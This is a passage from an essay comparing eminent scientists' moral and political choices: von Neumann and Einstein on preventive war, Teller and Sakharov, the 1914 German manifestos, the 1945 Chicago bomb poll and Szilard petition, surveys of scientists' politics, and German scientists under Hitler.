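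Haldane could also be cautious about enemies. In 1934, when he was president of the Genetical Society, a member proposed that it publicly correct Nazi claims about Jewish "blood". Haldane detested the Nazis and helped refugees from Germany, but he chose not to lead a protest because he feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". The members voted ten to five against a general proposal to let the committee speak to the press.

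### Von Neumann and Einstein on war with the Soviet Union

John von Neumann and Albert Einstein were among the first professors at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and both came from Jewish families in central Europe. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary of von Neumann for Life magazine, Blair (1957) reports a colleague's view that Einstein might think about something for years, while von Neumann solved a problem immediately or not at all. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to man.

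Von Neumann is the standard example of a genius who wanted nuclear war, mainly because of one remark about the Soviet Union: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He supposedly added that if someone suggested bombing at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one.

Writers usually trace these words to Blair's obituary, which appeared less than three weeks after von Neumann's death, though an earlier source may exist. Blair dates the remark to 1950 but does not say who heard it, and he cites no letter, recording or minutes. The date is slightly odd because, according to Blair, von Neumann wanted to use the bomb before the Soviets could develop their own, and they had already tested one in August 1949. He may have adapted the argument and wanted to attack while they still had only a few bombs. The remark also sounds like an attempt to top someone else's line, and Blair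 describes von Neumann as fond of parties and jokes.

There is better evidence for von Neumann's general attitude than for the remark. Blair, who admired him and had no obvious reason to make him look bloodthirsty, calls him one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war. In November 1951 von Neumann wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war, and that America should therefore arm as fast as possible. In 1955 he told a Senate committee that he was violently opposed to communism and more militaristic than most people. None of this establishes the wording of the remark, and arming for a war is not the same as starting one. It is safe to call him a hawk who favoured preventive war in the late 1940s, but much less safe to treat the quotation as a serious proposal to attack in 1950.

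Einstein wanted the opposite policy for a similar reason. In the Atlantic Monthly in 1945 he called on the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to form a world government with control over military power. Two years later he accepted that America needed a stock of atomic bombs to deter attack, but wanted it to promise not to use them first. Von Neumann also thought world government was inevitable, "and the sooner the better", as Blair puts it, but he believed it could never come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

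Much of their disagreement was therefore about a forecast. If, for example, a war now would kill 50 million people and a later one 200 million, an immediate attack leads to fewer expected deaths only when the chance of the later war is above 25%. Two people who care only about saving lives will disagree about attacking if one thinks the later war is almost certain and the other puts the risk at 10%. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without such a war, which counts against von Neumann's near-certainty, though the risk may still have been high.

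Their experiences may partly explain why their forecasts differed. Von Neumann lived through several months of communist rule in Hungary in 1919, when he was fifteen, and later said it had confirmed his hatred of Marxism. Einstein was a socialist, and he had seen what nationalism did to Germany. But even if Einstein had shared von Neumann's forecast, he might have refused to kill 50 million people, on the grounds that starting a war is worse than failing to prevent one. That would be a moral difference, but Einstein never had to say what he would do if he were sure war was coming.

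### Teller and Sakharov on the hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller and Andrei Sakharov did comparable work for opposing governments. Teller campaigned for the American hydrogen bomb while many of his colleagues advised against it, and in 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. Sakharov was the main designer of the first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, and helped develop the more powerful design tested in 1955.

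Teller and Sakharov later became symbols of the obedient and the rebellious scientist, but Sakharov largely agreed with Teller about the original decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and built the bomb anyway. He also thought that American physicists had treated Teller unfairly.

Sakharov and Teller disagreed about nuclear testing. In 1958 Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people, mostly over the thousands of years during which its radioactive carbon lasts. The same year Teller and Albert Latter compared the danger from worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because even if all 10,000 deaths fell on the roughly 3 billion people then alive, one megaton would expose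 each person to a risk of only about one in 300,000. Teller disagreed about the facts, since he doubted that such small doses did any harm, but he also thought that testing was worth a small risk because it made war less likely. Sakharov was concerned about the 10,000 victims, who had no say and whom nobody would ever identify.

The two men's conduct is harder to compare. In 1954 Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were not in the hands of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. Many physicists never forgave him, but he kept the government's support. Sakharov was removed from secret work in 1968 after circulating an essay on intellectual freedom, and spent almost seven years in internal exile from January 1980. Sakharov took the greater risk, but nobody knows how Teller would have behaved in Moscow. Teller broadly agreed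 with his government about the Soviet Union, and when he opposed it over the 1963 test ban treaty, he could safely say so to the Senate.

When Sakharov and Teller met in Washington in 1988, they were still arguing, this time about missile defence. Both wanted to prevent a nuclear war, but Sakharov thought a missile shield would make war more likely, while Teller thought it would make people safer.

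### When the same person changes his mind

A person's general ability changes fairly little during most of adult life, so it can't by itself explain why he gives up one view for another. It might still help explain the change if he reached the new view by reasoning. Three famous conversions provide some evidence.

Of the scientists compared here, Einstein changed his position on military service the fastest. In a speech in New York in December 1930, he argued that if just 2% of the men called up refused to fight, governments would be powerless, because they could not imprison so many people. In July 1933, six months after Hitler took power, he wrote to a French pacifist that if he were a Belgian he would now gladly serve in the army, since he would be helping to save European civilisation. He insisted that he had not abandoned his principles and hoped that refusing service would one day be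 an effective method again.

Einstein changed his position because circumstances had changed. His goal stayed the same, but he stopped believing that refusal would serve it against Germany. Reaching that conclusion took some judgement, and many pacifists condemned him for it. But it did not require his talent for physics, as many people without it came to the same view during the 1930s. As a Jewish refugee whose property the Nazis had seized, he also had reason to notice the danger early.

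Bertrand Russell was a philosopher and logician, not a scientist, but nobody doubts his reasoning ability. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should use its monopoly of the atomic bomb to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, threatening war if necessary. In a letter of May 1948 he wrote that a war might devastate western Europe but would still be worth fighting, because it would end communism and establish world government. Ten years later he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in 1961, aged 89, he went to prison for his part in anti-nuclear protests.

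In a BBC interview in 1959, Russell said that the two positions were consistent. He said he had always thought that a war between two nuclear powers would be a disaster, so a threat that made sense when only one side had the bomb no longer did. If so, he applied the same principle to new facts, first the Soviet bomb of 1949 and then the hydrogen bomb. His account is plausible, but he is not a reliable witness, because earlier in the 1950s he had denied ever supporting such a threat. He later explained that he had given the advice so casually that he soon forgot it.

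Von Neumann responded differently to the news of the first Soviet test. He went to Los Alamos to start the calculations for an American hydrogen bomb, and a few years later he became one of the main scientific advocates of intercontinental missiles. One of these two logicians, both among the best of the century, eventually concluded that the arms race had to stop, while von Neumann concluded that America had to win it.

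Sakharov's change took the longest and gives the best evidence that reasoning can alter a moral view. When he joined the bomb project in 1948, he considered himself a soldier in a scientific war and thought that peace required both sides to have the weapon. When Stalin died in 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife about Stalin's humanity, a letter that later embarrassed him. In 1955, at a banquet after a successful test, he proposed a toast that such bombs should explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Nedelin, the senior officer present, replied with a crude joke implying that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others.

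Sakharov next estimated the number of deaths from fallout. Few people could have done this work, and it turned a vague worry into a number of victims for whom he felt responsible. He then tried to stop particular tests. In 1961 Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues for interfering in politics. In 1962 Sakharov failed to prevent a test that he considered a pointless duplicate of another, and wept at his desk. He had learned how little influence the designers of the bomb had over it. By 1964 he was attacking one of Lysenko's allies in the Academy of Sciences and speaking openly of the arrest and death of genuine scientists, which Haldane had called rumours.

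Reasoning therefore contributed to Sakharov's change, but so did humiliation and a growing knowledge of how the Soviet government worked. His belief that an unknown person thousands of years in the future mattered as much as a neighbour did not come from his arithmetic. Other people at the laboratory could follow the calculation. Yakov Zeldovich, whose gifts as a physicist were at least comparable, left weapons work for cosmology and stayed out of dissident politics. To show that ability helped, one would have to know whether the abler members of the laboratory were more likely to turn against testing, and one case is not enough to establish that.

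### What the choice of pairs rules out

The pairs show that scientists of similar ability can reach opposite conclusions about weapons and dictatorships while sharing many aims. Einstein, von Neumann and Russell all found world government appealing, for example. Von Neumann's views on bombing are therefore not enough to prove that a brilliant man can have monstrous goals, since they might have followed from a goal he shared with Einstein and a more pessimistic forecast.

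These cases do not show how common such disagreements are, because these men became famous partly for their quarrels. Einstein and Russell issued a joint appeal against nuclear war in 1955, and von Neumann and Teller held similar views of the Soviet Union. Comparing these pairs instead would have made eminent scientists look united.

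## Votes, petitions and surveys of scientists

Votes, petitions and surveys cover many scientists at once, so nobody has to choose which two to compare. A secret ballot is the most informative, because it shows how many people are on each side. A petition shows only who signed, and the others may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen it.

### The German manifestos of 1914

On 4 October 1914, two months into the First World War, every major German newspaper printed an appeal to the civilised world signed by 93 professors, writers, artists and musicians, many of them famous abroad. In the English translation, *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (1914), six paragraphs in a row begin with "It is not true". The signers denied that Germany had caused the war, that it had done wrong in invading neutral Belgium, and that its soldiers had harmed Belgian civilians except in desperate self-defence.

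In *Physiker im „Krieg der Geister“*, Wolff (2001) counts 15 natural scientists among the signers. They included the physicists Max Planck, Wilhelm Röntgen, Wilhelm Wien and Philipp Lenard, seven chemists (including Fritz Haber, Emil Fischer and Walther Nernst), and the mathematician Felix Klein. The historian Roy MacLeod adds seven professors of medicine. Twelve of these 22 men had won a Nobel Prize in science or would later win one.

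The signers had no reliable information about what the army had done in Belgium. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz told Wien in 1915 that nobody could have blamed them for writing "we cannot believe it", but that they had instead solemnly asserted things they could not know. Several had not read the text. Klein, who had heard that the wording was not final, signed without seeing it, as did Planck and Fischer. Their signatures show trust in the government and in colleagues more than a considered judgement about Belgium. Somebody may have added the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster's name without his consent.

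The organisers also chose whom to ask, and they wanted names that would impress neutral countries, so the list doesn't show how many German scientists agreed. Mommsen's *Wissenschaft, Krieg und die Berliner Akademie der Wissenschaften* traces the text to a draft by the playwright Ludwig Fulda and reports that a navy propaganda expert contributed to it.

The physiologist Georg Nicolai wrote a reply arguing that technology and transport were drawing the nations towards a common civilisation, and asking for signatures in support of a union of Europeans. The *Manifesto to the Europeans* entry in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein reports that it went to a large number of professors. Only three people signed it besides Nicolai: Einstein, Foerster, whose name was also on the first manifesto, and Otto Buek, a philosophy graduate. Nicolai later said that Einstein had helped to write it, but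 the *Introduction to Volume 8* of the Collected Papers calls this doubtful. The reply first appeared in print in Switzerland in 1917.

Three scientists signed Nicolai's text and 22 signed the manifesto of the 93, but scientific opinion may not have split in that proportion, because opposing the war was much riskier than supporting it. A declaration of 16 October 1914 is a better guide. Its signatories also denied that German militarism and German culture were opposed, and Wolff reports that there were more than 4,000 of them, nearly the whole teaching staff of Germany's 53 universities and technical colleges. The University of Stuttgart calls the declaration even sharper in tone than the manifesto. The position of the eminent scientists who signed the manifesto was therefore not unusual among German academics.

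British scientists were just as loyal to their own country. On 21 October 1914, 117 British scholars, including the physicists J. J. Thomson and Lord Rayleigh, replied that for Britain this was "a war of defense, waged for liberty and peace", in the version that the University of Stuttgart reproduces. On 1 August, Thomson and the chemist William Ramsay had signed a protest that called going to war with Germany a sin against civilisation, but after Germany invaded Belgium, both signed the October reply. That autumn, a physicist's nationality predicted his public opinion of the war far better than any measure of his ability could have.

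In private, German scientists were less united than the lists suggest. Early in 1915 Wien asked physicists to sign a request that nobody cite more English papers than German ones. Some prominent colleagues signed, but MacLeod notes that Friedrich Paschen refused. Wolff finds a deep division between nationalists and internationalists in the letters of 23 leading physicists. The Prussian Academy of Sciences argued for months over whether to expel its French members. Mommsen reports that in July 1915 a very narrow majority, led by Planck and the Egyptologist Adolf Erman, voted to postpone any action against enemy academies until after the war.

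After the war the pacifist lawyer Hans Wehberg asked the surviving signers of the first manifesto whether they stood by it. *Tragic Mistake*, an American newspaper report, counts 78 survivors, of whom 39 expressed regret, 16 did not and 23 did not answer. *"Kultur" Manifesto* (1920), a cable in New Zealand's Dominion newspaper, counts 75, of whom 16 refused to recant and 17 did not reply, which would leave 42 who recanted. So about half of the survivors recanted, but neither report separates the scientists from the rest. Regret in 1920 is also weak evidence of better moral judgement, since Germany had lost the war and the manifesto had damaged the signers' reputations abroad. Planck's change of mind is more impressive because it came during the war. At Lorentz's suggestion he wrote an open letter, which a Dutch newspaper printed in April 1916, to repair the impression that German scholars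 looked down on other cultures.

### Advice on using the atomic bomb

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the American wartime bomb project. By 1945 it had finished its main tasks, and some of its scientists began to consider how the government should use the weapon.

A committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Nazi Germany, completed a report on 11 June 1945. The Atomic Heritage Foundation names Eugene Rabinowitch as its main author. The committee expected other countries to have nuclear bombs within ten years, and thought the United States would then be especially vulnerable because so much of its population and industry was in a few large cities. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert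 or on a barren island instead. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan afterwards, the committee said, if the Allies and the American public approved.

Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project, passed the report to Washington with a covering note. He objected that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also feared that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

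The government then asked a scientific panel for its opinion. The members were three Nobel laureates, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory that built the bomb. They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed with one another and claimed no special competence in political or military questions. But on 16 June they advised that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", because they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

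Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prevent an arms race, whereas the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. There were practical reasons to doubt that it would. If the Americans had exploded a bomb over Tokyo Bay at night, for example, its light would have peaked after about 1.5 seconds and fallen to a tenth of the peak by about 8 seconds. Few officials would have seen it, it might have blinded those who did, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb on a forest near Tokyo would have left felled and burned trees over an area about 3 kilometres across. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have had as much effect as the attacks on two distant cities, but nobody can know.

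### The Chicago poll

In July Compton suggested a poll at the Chicago laboratory. Daniels (1945) reports in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave excerpts from a secret letter to eight section chiefs, who showed the questions individually to some of their staff. Each voter put the number of the option closest to his view in an envelope. There were 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
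|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender" before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then "a new opportunity for surrender" before full use | 39 | 26% |
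| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate their effectiveness in public | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons "as secret as possible" and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The transcribed memo dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The nearest Thursdays were 12 and 19 July. Histories of the bomb usually give the 12th, which is also more likely because a copyist could easily mistake a 2 for an 8.

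Both sides could claim to have won. Compton later wrote that 87% had voted for military use, at least if other means failed, which is the total for the first three options. His opponents could say that 83% wanted a demonstration, the total for the second, third and fourth. Both sums are correct, and both include the 72% of voters who chose a demonstration followed, if necessary, by full use.

The most popular option, "a military demonstration in Japan", was also ambiguous, and nobody asked the 69 people who voted for it what they meant. It could mean bombing an empty forest or a naval base with thousands of people in it. Voters thinking of the forest would have been horrified by the attack on Hiroshima, while those thinking of the naval base might have accepted it as the demonstration, provided that Japan then had a real chance to surrender.

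The clearest result is that few people supported immediate full use. Daniels estimated that about two thirds of the eligible academic staff had voted, so roughly 75 had not. Even if all of them had preferred option 1, its share would have risen only to 44%. The vote does not establish what scientists elsewhere thought, because neither the nearby Argonne Laboratory nor Los Alamos, where others were building the bombs, took part.

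### The Szilard petition

On 17 July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers at the laboratory petitioned the president. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that atomic attacks on Japan "could not be justified" unless the United States first published its surrender terms in detail and Japan refused them. Even then, he wanted the president to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The poll had not mentioned surrender terms, so someone could vote for option 1, 2 or 3 and also sign the petition.

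The signers held many kinds of jobs. They included Eugene Wigner and Robert Mulliken, who both later won Nobel Prizes, as well as a technician and a "computer", a woman employed to do calculations. Eleven had "junior" in their job titles, and at least twelve worked in biology or health. Biologists may have thought more about what radiation does to people, but the list does not show whether they were more likely to sign, because it does not give the number of biologists at the laboratory.

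Gene Dannen, who published an online edition of Szilard's petition, concludes that officials probably used lists of the signers to retaliate against them. The official lists he found sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date when each left the project. If scientists expected retaliation, some who agreed with Szilard would not have signed. The Atomic Heritage Foundation counts another 67 signatures at the project's site in Oak Ridge, and reports that neither President Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

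### Consequences and what is permissible

Most of the disagreement in June 1945 was about consequences. Franck's committee predicted that a surprise attack would cause an arms race and do little to end the war. Compton predicted that an attack would save lives. The two groups also cared about different periods, the panel about the next few months and the committee about the decades after the war. Someone who thought preventing a future nuclear war mattered more than ending the Second World War quickly could accept all of the panel's predictions and still reject its advice.

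Szilard's argument depended less on predictions. He warned that whichever country set the precedent might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation", but he also thought the United States owed Japan an offer of terms before an atomic attack. That duty would hold even if the offer was likely to fail. He accepted that the United States might be forced to use the bomb if Japan refused, so even he did not claim that bombing a city is always wrong.

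In the poll, only options 4 and 5 ruled out military use in this war. Together they received 19 votes, or 13%, and some of those voters may have been thinking only of the arms race. This suggests that few voters had an absolute moral objection to using the bomb. A moral disagreement may also lie behind the other votes, because option 1 refers to the human cost "to our armed forces" and leaves out Japanese lives. Two voters could have made the same forecast but chosen differently because only one of them counted Japanese civilians. Daniels could have separated moral disagreements from disagreements about forecasts by also asking voters whether they would still want a demonstration first if they knew it would fail.

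The same issue came up more clearly in 1949. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all advised against it. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had written that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

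The eight gave different reasons in two statements. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never produce it. They argued that the extreme dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an effective reply if the Soviet Union built one anyway. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They thought it wrong on ethical principles to start developing it, and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to do so.

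Fermi and Rabi condemned the bomb in stronger moral language than the majority did, but their recommendation was weaker. The majority wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it, while Fermi and Rabi would have made the commitment depend on the Soviet response. They could consistently think the weapon evil in anyone's hands and believe that the country might have to build one if its enemy refused to stop. How strongly someone condemns a weapon is therefore a poor guide to whether he would ever build it.

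Fermi and Oppenheimer had both recommended direct military use of the atomic bomb in 1945. By 1949 the war was over and the proposed hydrogen bomb was perhaps a thousand times as powerful, so both could have applied the same principles to different facts. Lawrence, who had agreed with them in 1945, now campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, as did Edward Teller. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to continue.

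### Scientists' party politics

Federal records of political donations cover far more scientists than these votes, though they are weaker evidence about morality. Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues (2022) found that in recent years less than 10% of American scientists' donations went to Republicans. Before 2000 the donations were more evenly divided. Political donors are unusually committed, so these figures probably exaggerate how one-sided scientists in general are.

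The best comparison with the public comes from a 2009 survey by the Pew Research Center, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's blog post *American scientists are mostly Democrats, with almost no Republicans* (2020). Among American scientists, 55% called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans, compared with 35% and 23% of the public. When Pew included independents who leaned towards a party, the figures were 81% and 12% for scientists and 52% and 35% for the public. Pew drew its scientists from members of a large scientific society, who may be more interested in public affairs than other scientists.

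Distinguished scientists seem to share their colleagues' political leanings, but more strongly. Everett Ladd and Seymour Martin Lipset analysed a 1969 survey of about 60,000 American academics and found that those who had published more and worked at better universities were more liberal. But these universities have their own political cultures, so working there may have made them more liberal. Scientists' advice on the atomic bomb followed no such pattern. Compton, Fermi and Lawrence had already won Nobel Prizes when they supported direct use, and so had Franck, who proposed a demonstration.

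These votes, petitions and surveys don't show that scientists are more or less moral than other people, since people with equally good principles can hold opposing political views.

### Ability, self-selection and surroundings

Scientists may lean to one side politically because ability pushes people towards certain views. Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015) combined 67 studies and found an average correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing social attitudes, such as deference to authority. Jedinger and Burger (2022) found an average correlation of about 0.07 between ability and conservative economic views. So abler people tend to be somewhat more liberal on social questions and very slightly more in favour of free markets.

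A rough calculation shows how much of the difference in the Pew figures this could explain. Leaving out people who leaned to neither party, 87% of the scientists and 60% of the public leaned Democratic. Suppose that political leaning follows a bell curve and that scientists average two standard deviations above the public in ability (an IQ of 130), which is probably an overestimate. If ability and leaning Democratic correlated at 0.2, the Democratic share would rise from 60% to about 75%. Reaching 87% would require a correlation of about 0.4. Even 0.2 is probably too high for party choice, since economic views tend to move abler people towards the Republicans.

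Carl (2017), in *Cognitive Ability and Socio-political Beliefs and Attitudes*, tested the explanation more directly by comparing American academics with a representative sample of very able Americans. If ability were the whole explanation, the two groups would hold similar views. Ability accounted for most of the surplus of socially liberal views among academics, but less than half of the surplus of left-wing economic views. The relation between ability and political views is also sometimes nonlinear. Americans in roughly the top tenth for ability were more favourable to welfare for the poor than people whose ability was high but below that level.

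Self-selection is one possible explanation for the rest. Carl found in British data that very able people who also scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, tended to be more liberal and left-wing. If such people are more likely to want an academic career, universities will lean left even if they change nobody's views. The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody in the comparison had to choose between an academic career and another one.

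Another possibility is that universities prefer to hire liberals. A biologist writing in Why Evolution Is True doubts this, because he sat on many hiring and admissions committees and never heard anyone mention a candidate's politics. But his experience covers one field, and colleagues can be biased without saying so. Scientists may also adopt the views of the people they work with. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to record the ability and politics of many students at 18, then follow them all, whether or not they became scientists.

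The history of donations counts against ability as the main explanation. American scientists have stopped giving to Republicans since the 1990s, and their intelligence cannot have risen enough to explain this. Kaurov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the Republican Party's attitude to science. If they are right, many scientists changed their party loyalties without changing their principles.

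Mommsen reports that in June 1915 a German petition for extensive war aims gained 1,347 signatures from leading figures in intellectual life, mostly professors. A more moderate petition, which did not rule out annexing territory either, found few supporters. Compared with the public, German professors of 1915 were surely about as able as American scientists of 2009, but they publicly leaned towards the nationalist right. Ability and liberal views may have been weakly correlated in both countries, but if so, other influences hid the correlation in Germany.

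### Whether scientists vary more than other people

One simple measure of variation in a group is the chance that two randomly chosen members disagree. By the Pew figures, two American scientists would have leaned to opposite parties 19% of the time in 2009, compared with 36% for two members of the public. So American scientists varied less than other Americans in their party politics, and there is no sign in the later donation records that this has changed. Carl also finds that British academics are further to the left than the British public, but this difference in averages doesn't show that their views vary less.

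In 1945 the difference was reversed, at least in Chicago. Late that year, pollsters for Fortune magazine asked Americans about the atomic attacks on Japan. About 54% thought the country had been right to use the two bombs as it did, and 23% wished it had used many more before Japan could surrender. Another 14% would first have dropped one on an uninhabited area, and about 5% would not have used any. If we group these answers into three categories (immediate use, a demonstration first, and no use) and leave out people with no opinion, two randomly chosen members of the public would disagree about 33% of the time.

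Two randomly chosen voters in the Chicago poll had a 44% chance of disagreeing, or 54% if option 2, the ambiguous "military demonstration", counts as immediate use. Either way, the scientists disagreed more than the public. But the timing affects the comparison, because the public answered after Japan had surrendered, when many people believed that the bombs had ended the war, whereas the scientists voted before anyone knew what would happen. Some of the scientists' greater disagreement may therefore have been uncertainty about the outcome.

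Germany in 1914 differs from both American cases because scientists and the public seemed equally united. In August all the parties in parliament voted for the war loans, including the Social Democrats, who had held peace rallies days earlier. More than 4,000 university teachers then signed a declaration supporting the army. With so little open dissent in the country, the signatures cannot show whether scientists agreed more than other Germans did.

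## German scientists under National Socialism

People who think that intelligence improves morals point to the brilliant physicists who left Germany under Hitler, and their opponents point to the brilliant ones who stayed and served the regime.

### Aaronson's wartime argument

Aaronson concedes that some Nazis held doctorates and prestigious chairs. He thinks that most of them were second-rate and resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideology. He names Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, who both helped to create quantum mechanics, as two of the only exceptions. For the Allies he lists fifteen scientists who, he says, built the weapons and broke the codes that won the war, from Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi to the codebreaker Alan Turing. (One name is a mistake, since Lise Meitner refused to work on the atomic bomb.)

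He calls the war a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He thinks the more moral side won, partly because its morality attracted abler and more thoughtful people. This view combines two claims. The first is that able people were more likely to see what was wrong with Nazism, and the second is that decent countries gain talent while persecuting ones lose it. The second could be true even if the first were false, because a government can drive out brilliant people whose morals are no better than those of the colleagues they leave behind.

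Several readers replied that the Allies were not simply the moral side. One, signing as Noah, pointed out that the Red Army did by far the most fighting against Germany, under a dictator who had purged his own intellectuals. The timing of the war also counts against Aaronson. Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first atomic bomb test, so the most famous work by the scientists on his list played no part in defeating Hitler. Codebreaking helped but didn't win the war in the east.

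A reader called TGGP thought that Germany's defeat in the Second World War needed no moral explanation, because Germany and its partners had attacked empires that controlled most of the world, and the smaller side usually loses. TGGP added that something very similar had happened in the First World War, before there were any Nazis. Germany lost that war even though it still had Haber, Einstein, Max Born and James Franck, so having such scientists was not enough to win, though losing them may have hurt Germany in the second war. Aaronson said only that talent was part of the reason for the Allied victory, so these replies narrow his claim without refuting it.

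When Tom Bouely brought up Hitler's rocket engineers, Aaronson answered that the good side had better scientists, who built better weapons. That is true of nuclear physics, but German engineers built the first long-range ballistic missile, and German chemists made the first nerve gases, tabun and sarin.

Aaronson thinks intelligence goes with sound moral decisions in unfamiliar situations but not with kindliness. Germany in 1933 is a good place to test this view, because hardly any professor had seen a modern state dismiss his colleagues for their Jewish ancestry. A rude professor who opposed the dismissals supports Aaronson's claim, while one who accepted them does not, even if he was kind to a Jewish friend.

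A reader called Lattice objected that Aaronson was generalising from anecdotes and a tiny sample. The same objection applies to anyone who cites a few brilliant Nazis as counterexamples.

### From protest to campaigning

The table roughly ranks ten scientists, from open opposition at the top to campaigning for Nazi ideas in science at the bottom. The order reflects how publicly each man supported the regime, not how much harm he did, which is much harder to establish.

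| Scientist | Conduct under Hitler | Joined the party | Nobel Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max von Laue, physicist | Opposed Nazi control of physics in public | No | 1914 |
| Max Planck, physicist | Avoided confrontation, but held a memorial for Haber | No | 1918 |
| Werner Heisenberg, physicist | Stayed and worked on the uranium project | No | 1932 |
| Adolf Butenandt, biochemist | Took an expelled Jew's post and did military research | 1936 | 1939 |
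| Pascual Jordan, physicist | Supported the regime enthusiastically | 1933 | None |
| Konrad Lorenz, zoologist | Lectured for the party's race policy office | 1938 | 1973 |
| Oswald Teichmüller, mathematician | Organised a boycott of a Jewish professor | 1931 | None |
| Ludwig Bieberbach, mathematician | Campaigned for "German mathematics" | 1937 | None |
| Philipp Lenard, physicist | Campaigned for "Aryan physics" | 1937 | 1905 |
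| Johannes Stark, physicist | Campaigned for "Aryan physics" and tried to control the field | 1930 | 1919 |

Laue took the clearest stand. In September 1933 Stark, whom the new government had put in charge of the national physics laboratory, announced at a congress in Würzburg that his laboratory would direct all German physics. Hoffmann and Walker (2004) recount in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* that Laue, speaking earlier at the congress, had compared the campaign against Einstein's physics with the Church's persecution of Galileo. The physicists elected someone other than Stark as president of their society, and Laue later kept Stark out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences. Nobody disciplined Laue for the speech or for blocking Stark. Yet Walker reports in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context* that even Laue privately reproached Einstein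 for his political conduct, telling him that people in Germany held nearly all the country's scholars responsible for it.

Planck, who had signed the manifesto of 1914, was more cautious. In 1933 he defended Einstein's scientific reputation but agreed that Einstein's politics had made it impossible for him to stay in the academy. In 1935 he held a memorial for Haber, who had died in exile the year before. The education ministry told professors not to attend, and most stayed away, though some sent their wives. Hoffmann and Walker consider the memorial the high point of public dissent by scientists under Hitler, though the participants insisted it was not a protest.

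Heisenberg never joined the party, and in 1937 the weekly newspaper of the SS attacked him as a "White Jew". He and Planck looked for good physicists who were "Aryan" enough to replace those who had left. Walker considers their wish to rebuild the field natural, but points out that it made both men seem to accept the racial policy. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg wanted the wartime uranium project to produce a bomb. Heisenberg was not a resister, but Aaronson is wrong to treat him as a rare case of a first-rate scientist who was a Nazi.

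Butenandt, who won a Nobel Prize for work on sex hormones, became director of a leading biochemical institute in Berlin in 1936 and joined the Nazi Party on 1 May that year. The institute's founding director, Carl Neuberg, had lost the post because he was Jewish. Proctor (2000), in *Adolf Butenandt (1903–1995)*, found that Butenandt took part in research for the air force and had his institute's most secret files destroyed. He also worked more closely than historians had suspected with researchers on a project that used blood and body parts from Auschwitz, though it is not certain how much he knew. Proctor found no evidence that he was antisemitic, and several cases in which he helped individual Jews. This fits Aaronson's distinction well, because Butenandt could be kind to people he knew while profiting from a law that wrecked his predecessor's career.

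Jordan, whom Hoffmann and Walker call an enthusiastic National Socialist, was a first-rate physicist. In 1938 Heisenberg proposed him for the Planck Medal, the physicists' highest honour, and wrote that Jordan had contributed at least as much to quantum mechanics as Born. He added that nobody could give Born the medal at the time. Born, who won the Nobel Prize in 1954, was of Jewish descent and had emigrated.

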